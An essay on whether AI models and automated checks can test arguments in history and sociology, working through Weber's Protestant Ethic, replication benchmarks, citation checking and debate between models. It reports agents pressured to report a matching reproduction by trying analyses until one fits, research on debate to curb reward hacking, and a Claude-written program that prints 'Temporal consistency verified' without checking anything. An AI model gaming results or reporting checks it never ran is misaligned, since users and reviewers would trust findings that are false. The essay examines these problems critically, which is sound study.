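Reproducing a statistical result is easy to score because the published number is known. In 2025 Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with as little guidance as possible. The first two groups reproduced the published results about equally often, and both succeeded far more often than the AI-led teams. The gap between the teams without AI and the AI-led teams was 57 percentage points. The teams without AI also found more major errors in the original studies than the teams that could use ChatGPT.

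Those chatbots came before agents that write and run code by themselves were common. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two such agents, Claude Code and Codex, on systematically selected papers and found that they can reproduce published results. It included only tasks for which people had run the original code three times and got identical results. This is a sensible way to separate the agents' failures from those of the original authors, but it leaves out much of the difficulty, since researchers often can't get the data at all, as those in the SCORE programme found.

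The same study tested whether agents give in to pressure, using some prompts that emphasised agreement with the published result over faithfully running the code. An agent that follows such a prompt may try different analyses until one matches, and its report would look like a successful reproduction.

Replicating a claim with new data is harder. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and doesn't give the agent the new data at the start. It awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints, which can show where an attempt went wrong. Agents also struggle when they have to build more of a study themselves. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent configurations 93 reproduction tasks from twelve research areas, many of them involving simulations. The best configuration fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, though it earned 59% of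 the available partial credit. The agents were weakest at validating their own results.

Even a perfect reproduction would leave most of the dispute about Weber unresolved. An agent could presumably recompute both Becker and Woessmann's estimates and those Edwards drew from the same data to contradict them, and match the published tables each time, but this would not show whose assumptions are right.

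### Essays that experts marked blind

In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, didn't flag 94% of the answers as suspicious, and on average marked them about half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. The AI did relatively worse in the final-year module.

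This was a realistic test, since the markers were doing their ordinary job. But they weren't checking whether the answers added anything new, as a journal article must, because an exam answer only has to show that a student understands what others have found.

Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested something closer to original philosophy. They trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, asked him and the model ten philosophical questions, and showed 25 experts on Dennett his answer to each question beside four from the model. The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. This is impressive for such an old model. But the experts were judging which answer sounded like Dennett, and an answer can sound like him without being a good argument.

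Nobody seems to have published a comparable test in history or sociology, in which referees judged full research papers without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The best-known example comes from machine learning, where in 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be by AI but not which, and one of the three papers received scores high enough for acceptance. One workshop paper is very little evidence about any field, and even less about a field where papers can't report experiments.

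Such a test would be cheap by the standards of AI research, but it would need many papers and several referees for each. Referees agree so little that a few of them could easily accept a poor AI paper or reject a good one by chance.

### Regularities, models and concepts

In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. A political scientist then wrote an essay asking whether social science has any problems like this, stated precisely and with solutions everyone would recognise, and he thought it did not. The question of why democracies don't fight each other, for example, is imprecise because it depends on what counts as a war.

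He still expected AI to contribute, in three ways that he ranked by likelihood:

1. **Finding regularities.** AI can search huge datasets for patterns that existing theories don't explain. The democratic peace began this way, as a statistical pattern, and most of the theories about it came later.
2. **Exploring formal models.** Where economists or political scientists already use game theory, AI can look for unknown equilibria or for conditions under which an old result fails.
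3. **Creating concepts.** An example is Albert Hirschman's idea that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, which he called "exit" and "voice". The essay gives AI a low chance of producing such ideas, because current models recombine what is in their training data.

The essay also warns that a program taking the first route, such as one that searches a database of wars, inherits the database's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths for counting a conflict as a war. The patterns it finds therefore depend on how somebody has already coded the events. The essay also suggests less glamorous uses, such as noticing that two fields have the same problem under different names, or finding contradictions in formal models. Automated theorem provers have already found a contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument.

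Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan's "Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation" (2024) is an example of the first route. They trained an algorithm to predict from police photographs which defendants a judge would jail before trial. The algorithm detected something in the faces that known factors such as age, race and the charge didn't explain. They then used it to generate pairs of faces that differed in this respect. People who looked at the pairs named two features that differed, being well groomed and having a heavy face.

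But the essay's ranking may underestimate what models can do with concepts. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain in words how people in a psychology experiment had used expert ratings to choose between two products. It suggested that they combined two simple rules. Written as a formula, this explanation predicted the choices better than the theories the original experimenters had considered. The researchers then improved the formula by examining the choices that it got wrong but that another model trained on millions of human decisions got right. This was a small theoretical contribution, and it passed the kind of test that Watts demands of explanations.

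People who create concepts also recombine existing ideas. Weber took "objective possibility" from a physiologist, and Passeron built the semi-proper name on a philosopher's theory of proper names. If this counts as creating concepts when sociologists do it, the model's result can't be disqualified just because psychologists already knew both rules. It is harder to say whether a model can tell which of its many possible combinations is worth keeping.

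The evidence for interpretation is more anecdotal. *The leading AI models are now very good historians* (Willison, 2025) describes a trial in which the historian Benjamin Breen gave OpenAI's o1 passages where the philosopher William James mentions the statisticians Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. The model's suggestions for interpreting them were useful. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) reports that models had just become interesting research assistants in philosophy, Schliesser's own field. Breen and Schliesser are both experts, and both knew they were reading a machine's work. An expert may also find a weak suggestion useful because it leads him to a better idea, in which case he deserves part of the credit.

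Together with the historians' results in Gao and colleagues' test, this makes it hard to argue that models can only handle facts. The evidence doesn't show that the models' interpretations are true, or better than a well-read colleague's.

### Benchmarks favour what can be checked

These results can mislead historians and sociologists if the tests leave out the central part of their work. The historian Dan Cohen points out that tests of historical knowledge use question-and-answer pairs to produce numerical scores. Qiu and colleagues count only 56 history questions among the more than 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test. Qiu and colleagues themselves sent ambiguous questions back for revision, and Gao and colleagues dropped the most contested ones.

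So the tests clearly favour the checkable part of the field, but this doesn't necessarily inflate the scores. HistBench consists entirely of checkable questions, and models did badly on it because the questions were about obscure sources. In the test on Chinese examinations, the models compared better with historians on reasoning than on facts. A benchmark can underrate a model as a discussion partner while overrating it as a judge of disputed questions.

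### Mathematics is a poor guide

A model that can help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might be expected to manage an essay on the Reformation. Some evidence suggests that the skills are fairly separate. Much of the recent progress in mathematics came from training models to reason at length before they answer. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, researchers had not systematically compared such models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. Gao and colleagues' results allow three comparisons:

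| Model | Score without extended reasoning | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved, and its score was still half that of Qwen3-235B, an older open model that is weaker at mathematics. Qwen's training on Chinese texts probably explains much of the gap, since a model can't deduce how Qing inspectors searched candidates. On RISE's company lists, the best score rose only from 60 to 61 in the eight months to October 2026, while models were settling conjectures that had been open for decades.

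Three pairs of scores on one subject can't settle whether progress in mathematics carries over to sociology and the humanities. Some skills do carry over. For example, coding agents that improved by practising on software can now rerun sociologists' regressions. But mathematical progress doesn't provide knowledge of the sources or a way to tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

### Good prose is a weaker signal

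Referees have often treated clear, confident writing as a sign of careful work, because writing well about a subject took time and some understanding. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds, using about two million preprints, including social science papers on the server SSRN. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published if they were probably written without AI, but less likely if they were probably written with it. Authors who seemed to have started using AI also posted more papers, over 50% more on SSRN.

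The software that identified AI-assisted papers makes mistakes, and complex language is only one part of good writing. The study also found that AI helped researchers whose first language isn't English, who had been at a disadvantage when writing style was treated as a signal of quality. Referees who pay less attention to style may be fairer to them.

In *Position*, a paper on simulated people in social research, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of models, like trusting referees, wrongly rely on coherent wording as a sign of coherent reasoning. In one of their examples, simulated residents at a town meeting about flood insurance all agree on a subsidy, citing "equity" and "resilience", but none mentions that some of them could lose their homes. A reader would see a reasonable consensus and might not notice the missing arguments.

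Schliesser concludes from his own use of models that someone who knows the subject has to check their output carefully, because the errors don't stand out. This can take so long that the tool saves little time. He therefore expects expertise to become more valuable.

### Journals and preprint servers

Journals responded first with rules about authorship. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, stated that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It also said that authors should disclose how they used such tools. Cambridge University Press, which publishes many journals in history and philosophy, adopted similar rules a month later. These rules rely on authors' honesty, because a journal that suspects undisclosed use usually can't prove it, since detection software also flags some human writing.

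Preprint servers have no referees, so they have less protection against large numbers of plausible papers. In late 2025 SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, began requiring submitting authors to link an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers. It also temporarily stopped accepting most papers about AI. Around the same time, the computer science section of arXiv stopped accepting surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

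These measures check who wrote a paper, or whether someone else has already read it. An ORCID makes it harder to submit under an invented name, but a real sociologist can still post a model-written argument that she hasn't checked. The arXiv rule would do much more harm in the humanities, where a large share of serious work consists of surveys and arguments for a position.

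## Checks that can be run on parts of an argument

A reader who can no longer judge a paper by its prose can still look up its quotations, redo its arithmetic and compare its dates, without first deciding whether its conclusion is right. Each of these is a partial check, which settles one component of an argument and leaves the rest open. A program can run some partial checks in a second, while others take scholars years. Weber's book has material for nearly all of these checks.

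### Quotations and citations

Checking a citation means asking whether the cited work exists, whether it contains the passage, and whether the passage supports the claim. A program can usually answer the first two questions by searching a catalogue and a scanned text. There was little reason to ask the first until language models began to invent references. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Models that search before they write presumably invent far fewer.

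The third question, whether the source supports the claim, is harder, and people often get it wrong too. In 2025 Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 studies of medical articles and found that about 17% of references did not properly support the claim. About half of those errors were serious. Models can help find them. In a 2025 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues, a model's judgments of whether sources supported medical statements matched the consensus of doctors 88% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for a historian who attributes a view to a whole chapter, because a medical statement often corresponds to only a sentence or two in its source.

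Writers have often attributed claims to Weber that he did not make. *The Beloved Myth* (Delacroix and Nielsen, 2001) quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who wrote that for Weber modern capitalism was "no more and no less than a creation of Protestantism". A check that confirmed only that Weber's book exists and is about this subject would accept the attribution. But Weber called almost exactly this view foolish and doctrinaire. A program with the full text could put the two sentences side by side, but a person would still have to decide whether Braudel misread Weber or thought that Weber's argument committed him to more than he admitted.

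A translation can also change the meaning of a quotation without looking wrong. A footnote in the original German, reprinted in Weber (2017), *Die protestantische Ethik und der »Geist« des Kapitalismus*, gives a figure of 954,060 marks of taxable capital for every 1,000 Protestants in the state of Baden in 1895. Stephen Kalberg's English version, Weber, *Notes for The Protestant Ethic*, gives the same figure as the tax itself. A program that compared only the numbers would miss the error, but a reader might notice that a tax of 954 marks for every Protestant man, woman and child would have been more than many workers earned in a year.

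Automatic searches are most useful for sources that hardly anyone reads. The historian Ghosh lists Richard Baxter, Lewis Bayly, Johannes Hoornbeek and others among the writers Weber cites, and notes that few specialists today have read them. Once someone has scanned Hoornbeek's works, a program can find a line in them in seconds, but it can't determine whether the line is typical of him. A model could also collect every passage where Baxter discusses riches, so a historian could see what Weber left out.

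### An addition error in Weber's school table

Weber opens his book with statistics from a study by his student Martin Offenbacher. One table gives the religion of pupils at secondary schools in Baden between 1885 and 1891. The German editor Johannes Winckelmann later recomputed it, and Kalberg prints the new figures in rounded form. All the figures below are percentages, in the order Protestant, Catholic, Jewish:

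| Type of school | Original | Sum | Recomputed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasien (classical) | 43, 46, 9.5 | 98.5 | 44, 46, 9 | 99 |
| Realgymnasien | 69, 31, 9 | **109** | 60, 30, 10 | 100 |
| Oberrealschulen | 52, 41, 7 | 100 | 52, 40, 8 | 100 |
| Realschulen | 49, 40, 11 | 100 | 50, 39, 11 | 100 |
| Höhere Bürgerschulen | 51, 37, 12 | 100 | 49, 40, 11 | 100 |

In 1957, more than fifty years after Weber published the table, the Swedish economic historian Kurt Samuelsson pointed out that its second row adds up to 109, an error that summing the row in a spreadsheet would have revealed immediately. Later editions kept printing the error, according to Grabmeier's *A critic of the sociologists' clinging to Weber's long-ago-debunked theory*, an article about a 1996 book by the sociologist Richard Hamilton.

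It would not have identified which figure was wrong. The most likely error is that 69 was written instead of 59, and correcting it would bring the sum to 99, but only someone with the original data could be sure. The first row's sum of 98.5 is also suspicious, though that row may leave out pupils of other religions, whereas a missing group cannot explain a sum above 100.

The correction reduces the Protestant lead at the Realgymnasien from 38 percentage points to 30. Since 37% of Baden's people were Protestant and 61% Catholic, that is still a large lead, and the error alone does little damage to Weber. (Grabmeier's article needs checking too. It puts the Protestant lead at the scientific schools at "21 percent", which matches no row in either version.)

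Another program, Statcheck, by Michèle Nuijten and colleagues, looks for similar impossibilities by recalculating p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In a 2016 study of psychology articles, about half of those Statcheck could check contained at least one p-value that didn't match the other numbers reported with it. In about one in eight of the checked articles, the mismatch might have changed the conclusion.

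A single result can depend on both arithmetic and judgement. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income had average growth of −0.1% a year. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and colleagues showed that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries, and they put average growth at 2.2%. But the faulty formula explained only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from choices the two sides disagreed about, namely which years to include and how much weight to give each country. A coding agent that only reran the spreadsheet would have reproduced the −0.1%.

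### Contradictions

Models have become much better at finding mistakes in a whole paper. Early in 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues gave several models 83 scientific papers with known errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among them. Later that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in machine learning papers, such as wrong formulas and tables that disagreed with the text. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263. The two results are not directly comparable because the second doesn't measure how many mistakes the model missed.

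Historical writing has fewer formulas, and its apparent contradictions often disappear on further reading. Baxter's warnings against riches seem to contradict his advice to choose the more gainful work. A program should flag the two passages, even if Weber was right that they are compatible.

A program can also check the structure of an argument after a model has extracted it. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude read four briefs from a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel she never meant to visit. Claude listed 40 arguments and 92 links between them, of which 52 were attacks and 40 were relations of support. It then wrote a program that confirmed that each link joined two arguments on the list. This check catches links to arguments that aren't on the list, but it would miss a link from the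 wrong listed argument. Claude's output also included a caveat that experts would have to judge the legal accuracy.

### Rival explanations for the same schools

Weber tested a rival explanation himself. Many rich German cities had turned Protestant in the sixteenth century, so Protestants might own more capital in 1900 simply because they had inherited it. Weber accepted that this explained part of the difference, but he thought it couldn't explain why Catholics who finished secondary school were less likely than Protestants to have attended a modern one, or why Catholic journeymen tended to stay in their crafts while Protestant ones moved into factories. The faulty table was part of his evidence on schools, so the error was in his argument that inheritance couldn't explain the whole difference.

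He compared the pupils with the population of the whole state. Suppose a state is 37% Protestant, but its only Realgymnasium is in a town that is 60% Protestant. If families use the nearest school, 60% of its pupils will be Protestant, regardless of their beliefs about work. Samuelsson suspected that the location of the schools explained much of the pattern, and Grabmeier reports that a reanalysis with an appropriate control found a difference near zero.

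Politics may also explain the school figures. George Becker reanalysed them in *Replication and reanalysis of Offenbacher's school enrollment study* (1997). His later article, *Educational "Preference" of German Protestants and Catholics*, challenged Weber's interpretation by pointing to the Kulturkampf, the conflict between German governments and the Catholic Church in the later nineteenth century. If Catholic families chose schools under the pressure of that conflict, their choices are poor evidence of a lasting religious attitude to business.

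A model can propose such rivals quickly, and a historian can then weigh them with likelihood ratios. But writing out the alternatives doesn't reliably improve people's judgement. Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues compared analysts who had just learned the method with analysts who hadn't, and found that those who hadn't were slightly more accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers did much more to improve accuracy.

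### Predicting sources nobody has read

A correct prediction about new evidence supports an explanation more strongly than a fit with evidence its author already knew. One of the best examples in the humanities is the decipherment of Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece. In 1952 the architect Michael Ventris proposed that its language was an early form of Greek and gave sounds to most of the signs. The archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up tablets that Ventris had not seen. When Blegen tried the proposed sounds on one of them, the word beside a drawing of a tripod read *ti-ri-po-de*. Drawings of jars with four handles, three handles and none stood beside words for "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless". These matches persuaded most doubters that Ventris could read the signs, though they gave little evidence of how the people who wrote the tablets lived.

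A historian can run a similar test on an unopened archive by writing down what she expects to find before she reads it. Her prediction has to be one that a scholar with a rival explanation would not make. "The merchants' diaries will mention God" is useless, because Puritans wrote about God whatever their reasons for working. A better prediction concerns merchants who had a local monopoly. If the pastors' teaching made merchants methodical, the monopolists should have kept accounts and hours as carefully as the rest, but if competition did, they should have been less careful.

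Old statistics that an author never used can serve the same purpose. Weber's claim about an ascetic compulsion to save implies that Protestants should have saved more than Catholics. Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf (2019), in *Weber Revisited*, tested this on late nineteenth-century Prussia and found that savings differed between Germans and Poles, but not between Protestants and Catholics. Prussia is no better a test of Weber here than it was for Becker and Woessmann, however, because the data are late and most of the Protestants were Lutheran.

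Delacroix and Nielsen tested a popular version of the thesis by comparing countries. If Protestantism helped start industrial capitalism, Protestant countries should have industrialised earlier. They compared wealth, savings, railways, infant mortality, the founding dates of stock exchanges, and the share of men working in farming and industry. Britain fitted the prediction, but mostly Catholic Belgium and France developed early, and the Protestant Nordic countries developed late. Overall, Delacroix and Nielsen found little support for this version of the thesis.

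A defender can answer that a few Protestant entrepreneurs were enough to start industry in a Catholic country. Delacroix and Nielsen note that this reply may rule out any prediction about how Protestant a country should be. The reply might still be true, but a defender who adopts it after seeing the results should say what evidence would count against it.

Even good social scientists should expect to fail many such tests. In a project that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used years of data on several thousand American families to predict how the children were doing at 15, which the organisers had kept from them. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and only around 5% of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. They did little better than a simple model with four variables. A sociologist may still be right about why poor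 children do worse on average, because an explanation of an average needn't predict what happens to one child.

### Having someone else repeat the work

Teams of people analysing the same data often reach different results. A researcher can have a hundred AI agents repeat an analysis overnight, but a hundred copies of one model provide little more independent evidence than a single analyst. Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

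Every model has also been trained on Weber and his commentators, so it would be better to give agents and historians the diaries without mentioning him, and ask each separately what reasons the diarists gave for their work. The agents might still infer the purpose of the test.

### Debate between models

If nobody has time to check an argument, two models can debate it to look for its faults. "AI Safety via Debate" (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models take turns defending opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. The judge doesn't have to follow the entire argument, because the debaters direct attention to the step on which they disagree.

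Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, one honestly and one to mislead, the judge did much better than with six random ones. Later experiments used long stories that the judge hadn't read, with multiple-choice questions about them:

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | With debate |
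|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018: digits | Classifier | Random pixels | 59% | 89% |
| Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023: stories | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024: stories | Language model | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024: stories | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software compared the debaters' quotations with the story and marked the exact ones as verified. The stories are the closest material in these experiments to the humanities, but debate helped there mainly because the debaters could show the judge passages it hadn't seen. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), 2024 experiments on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single adviser. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of debate, because an adviser that has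 to defend an answer it doesn't believe is unusually easy to beat.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helps a weaker judge even when the judge already has the whole task and the proposed answer, such as a piece of code or an abstract visual puzzle. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training on mathematics questions to make it harder for a model to exploit its grader. One version of the instructions tells the judge to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. Historians could not follow the second instruction, because every historical argument relies on other people's findings.

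Whether debate helps also depends on the kind of judge, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This is encouraging for a historian who wants to judge a debate between two models, but less so for a company that wants a cheap model to judge millions of debates.

All these tasks have an answer key, except perhaps the last, and even its result depends on knowing which judgements needed correcting. In 2025 Carro and several of the same colleagues tested debate on subjective questions. The models tended to choose the side they predicted the judge would favour, and when they spoke in turn the second speaker had an advantage. They were more persuasive when defending positions they already held, but their arguments for the other side were rated higher in quality when compared in pairs. Because the questions had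 no answer key, nobody could tell whether the judges had ended up closer to the truth.

Nobody seems to have tested debate between models on an open historical question, though it would probably help with parts of one. Two models could search Baxter's *Christian Directory*, which is more than a million words long, for passages that do and don't treat profit as a sign of God's favour, and the historian judging the debate would see the strongest passages on each side. But to decide whether merchants acted on those passages, the historian would have to rely on whichever model gave the more persuasive account.

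### Adversarial collaboration

Scholars can do something similar without models. In an adversarial collaboration, two opponents agree in advance on a test and on what each result would mean, then run it together, often with a neutral arbiter. In an early one on the Linda problem, Ralph Hertwig thought that people would stop making the conjunction error if the question used numbers of people and clear wording, and Daniel Kahneman disagreed. They ran experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter and published the results in 2001. Each side found some support in the results, but they still disagreed about what the results meant.

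A later attempt went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising once a person earns about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth, again with Mellers's help, reanalysed Killingsworth's data and published a joint answer in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising with income for the rest.

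Both disputes were about something the two sides could measure again. A defender and a critic of Weber could make a similar agreement about the monopoly merchants before either consulted the archive. They would have to settle what counts as methodical work and which towns were Calvinist enough. Much of their disagreement might emerge at that stage, which would be useful even if the archive held no relevant records.

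### The checks applied to Weber

| Component | Check | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter told believers to take the more gainful lawful work | Search his *Christian Directory* | The passage is there | Whether it is typical, and whether readers saw profit as a sign |
| Protestants were more common at modern schools | Add up the table | One row came to 109%; the corrected lead is 30 points, not 38 | Whether the schools were in Protestant towns |
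| Religious upbringing explains the choice of school | Look for rivals | Location and the Kulturkampf may fit the same figures | How much each contributed |
| The spirit of capitalism came after the doctrine | Compare dates | Jakob Fugger is a counterexample unless the definition excludes him | Whether his attitude was the same spirit |
| Protestants saved more | Compare savings in Prussia | Kersting and colleagues found no difference from Catholics | Whether late, mostly Lutheran Prussia is a fair case |
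| Protestant countries industrialised first | Compare countries | Delacroix and Nielsen found little support | Whether Weber claimed this |
| The pastors' teaching changed how merchants worked | Predict what unread diaries and account books contain | No such test seems to exist | Nearly everything |
| The argument as a whole | Give the sources to several analysts who don't know its author | No such test seems to exist | Whether they would agree, and why |

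The firmest result in the table is the addition error in the school figures, but those figures aren't among Weber's six statements. He used them to show that there was something to explain. If the difference in Baden was near zero, he had less reason to ask his question, but seventeenth-century believers might still have behaved as he described. Nobody has tested the step that most needs it.

### Whether small checks lend unearned authority

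A critic could object that such a table makes an interpretation look more scientific than it is. Readers may see a column of passed checks and conclude that a program has shown Weber to be right. Passeron had a similar worry about software for analysing texts. Some evidence supports the objection. In a 2012 experiment by Kimmo Eriksson, 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the abstracts of two research papers, one of which had an irrelevant equation added. People trained in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, while those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

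The objection is right that passing these checks adds little support for a conclusion. Suppose a historian whose explanation is true has a 99% chance of quoting a given source correctly, and one whose explanation is false has a 98% chance. One correct quotation then multiplies the odds on her explanation by about 1.01, and twenty multiply them by only 1.22, even if each counts as independent evidence. A single misquotation doesn't refute her explanation unless the argument depends on it. A total such as "19 of 20 checks passed" is misleading because it gives the spelling of a name the same weight as the link between teaching and conduct. Miranda warns that in mathematics a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Similarly, an accurate footnote is worse than no footnote if it doesn't support the claim it is attached to.

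It is better to run the checks and report each component separately, show the untested steps prominently, and say what each check could have found. Refusing to run them wouldn't make readers more careful. Readers already trust footnotes, tables and famous names, and sociologists trusted Weber's table for half a century without adding up its rows.

The checks themselves also need testing. In the legal example, the program that Claude wrote included a test for whether the arguments were in a chronologically possible order. As Bowers and Ludäscher print it, the program looks up which briefs each attack connects, then prints a tick with the words "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing anything. It also lists the disability organisations' brief before the respondent's, though they filed theirs a week later. A lawyer who saw the ticks would reasonably assume that the program had compared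 the dates. She could test this by moving one argument to an impossible date and running the program again. A historian can likewise plant a false quotation from Baxter before she trusts software to check the real ones.
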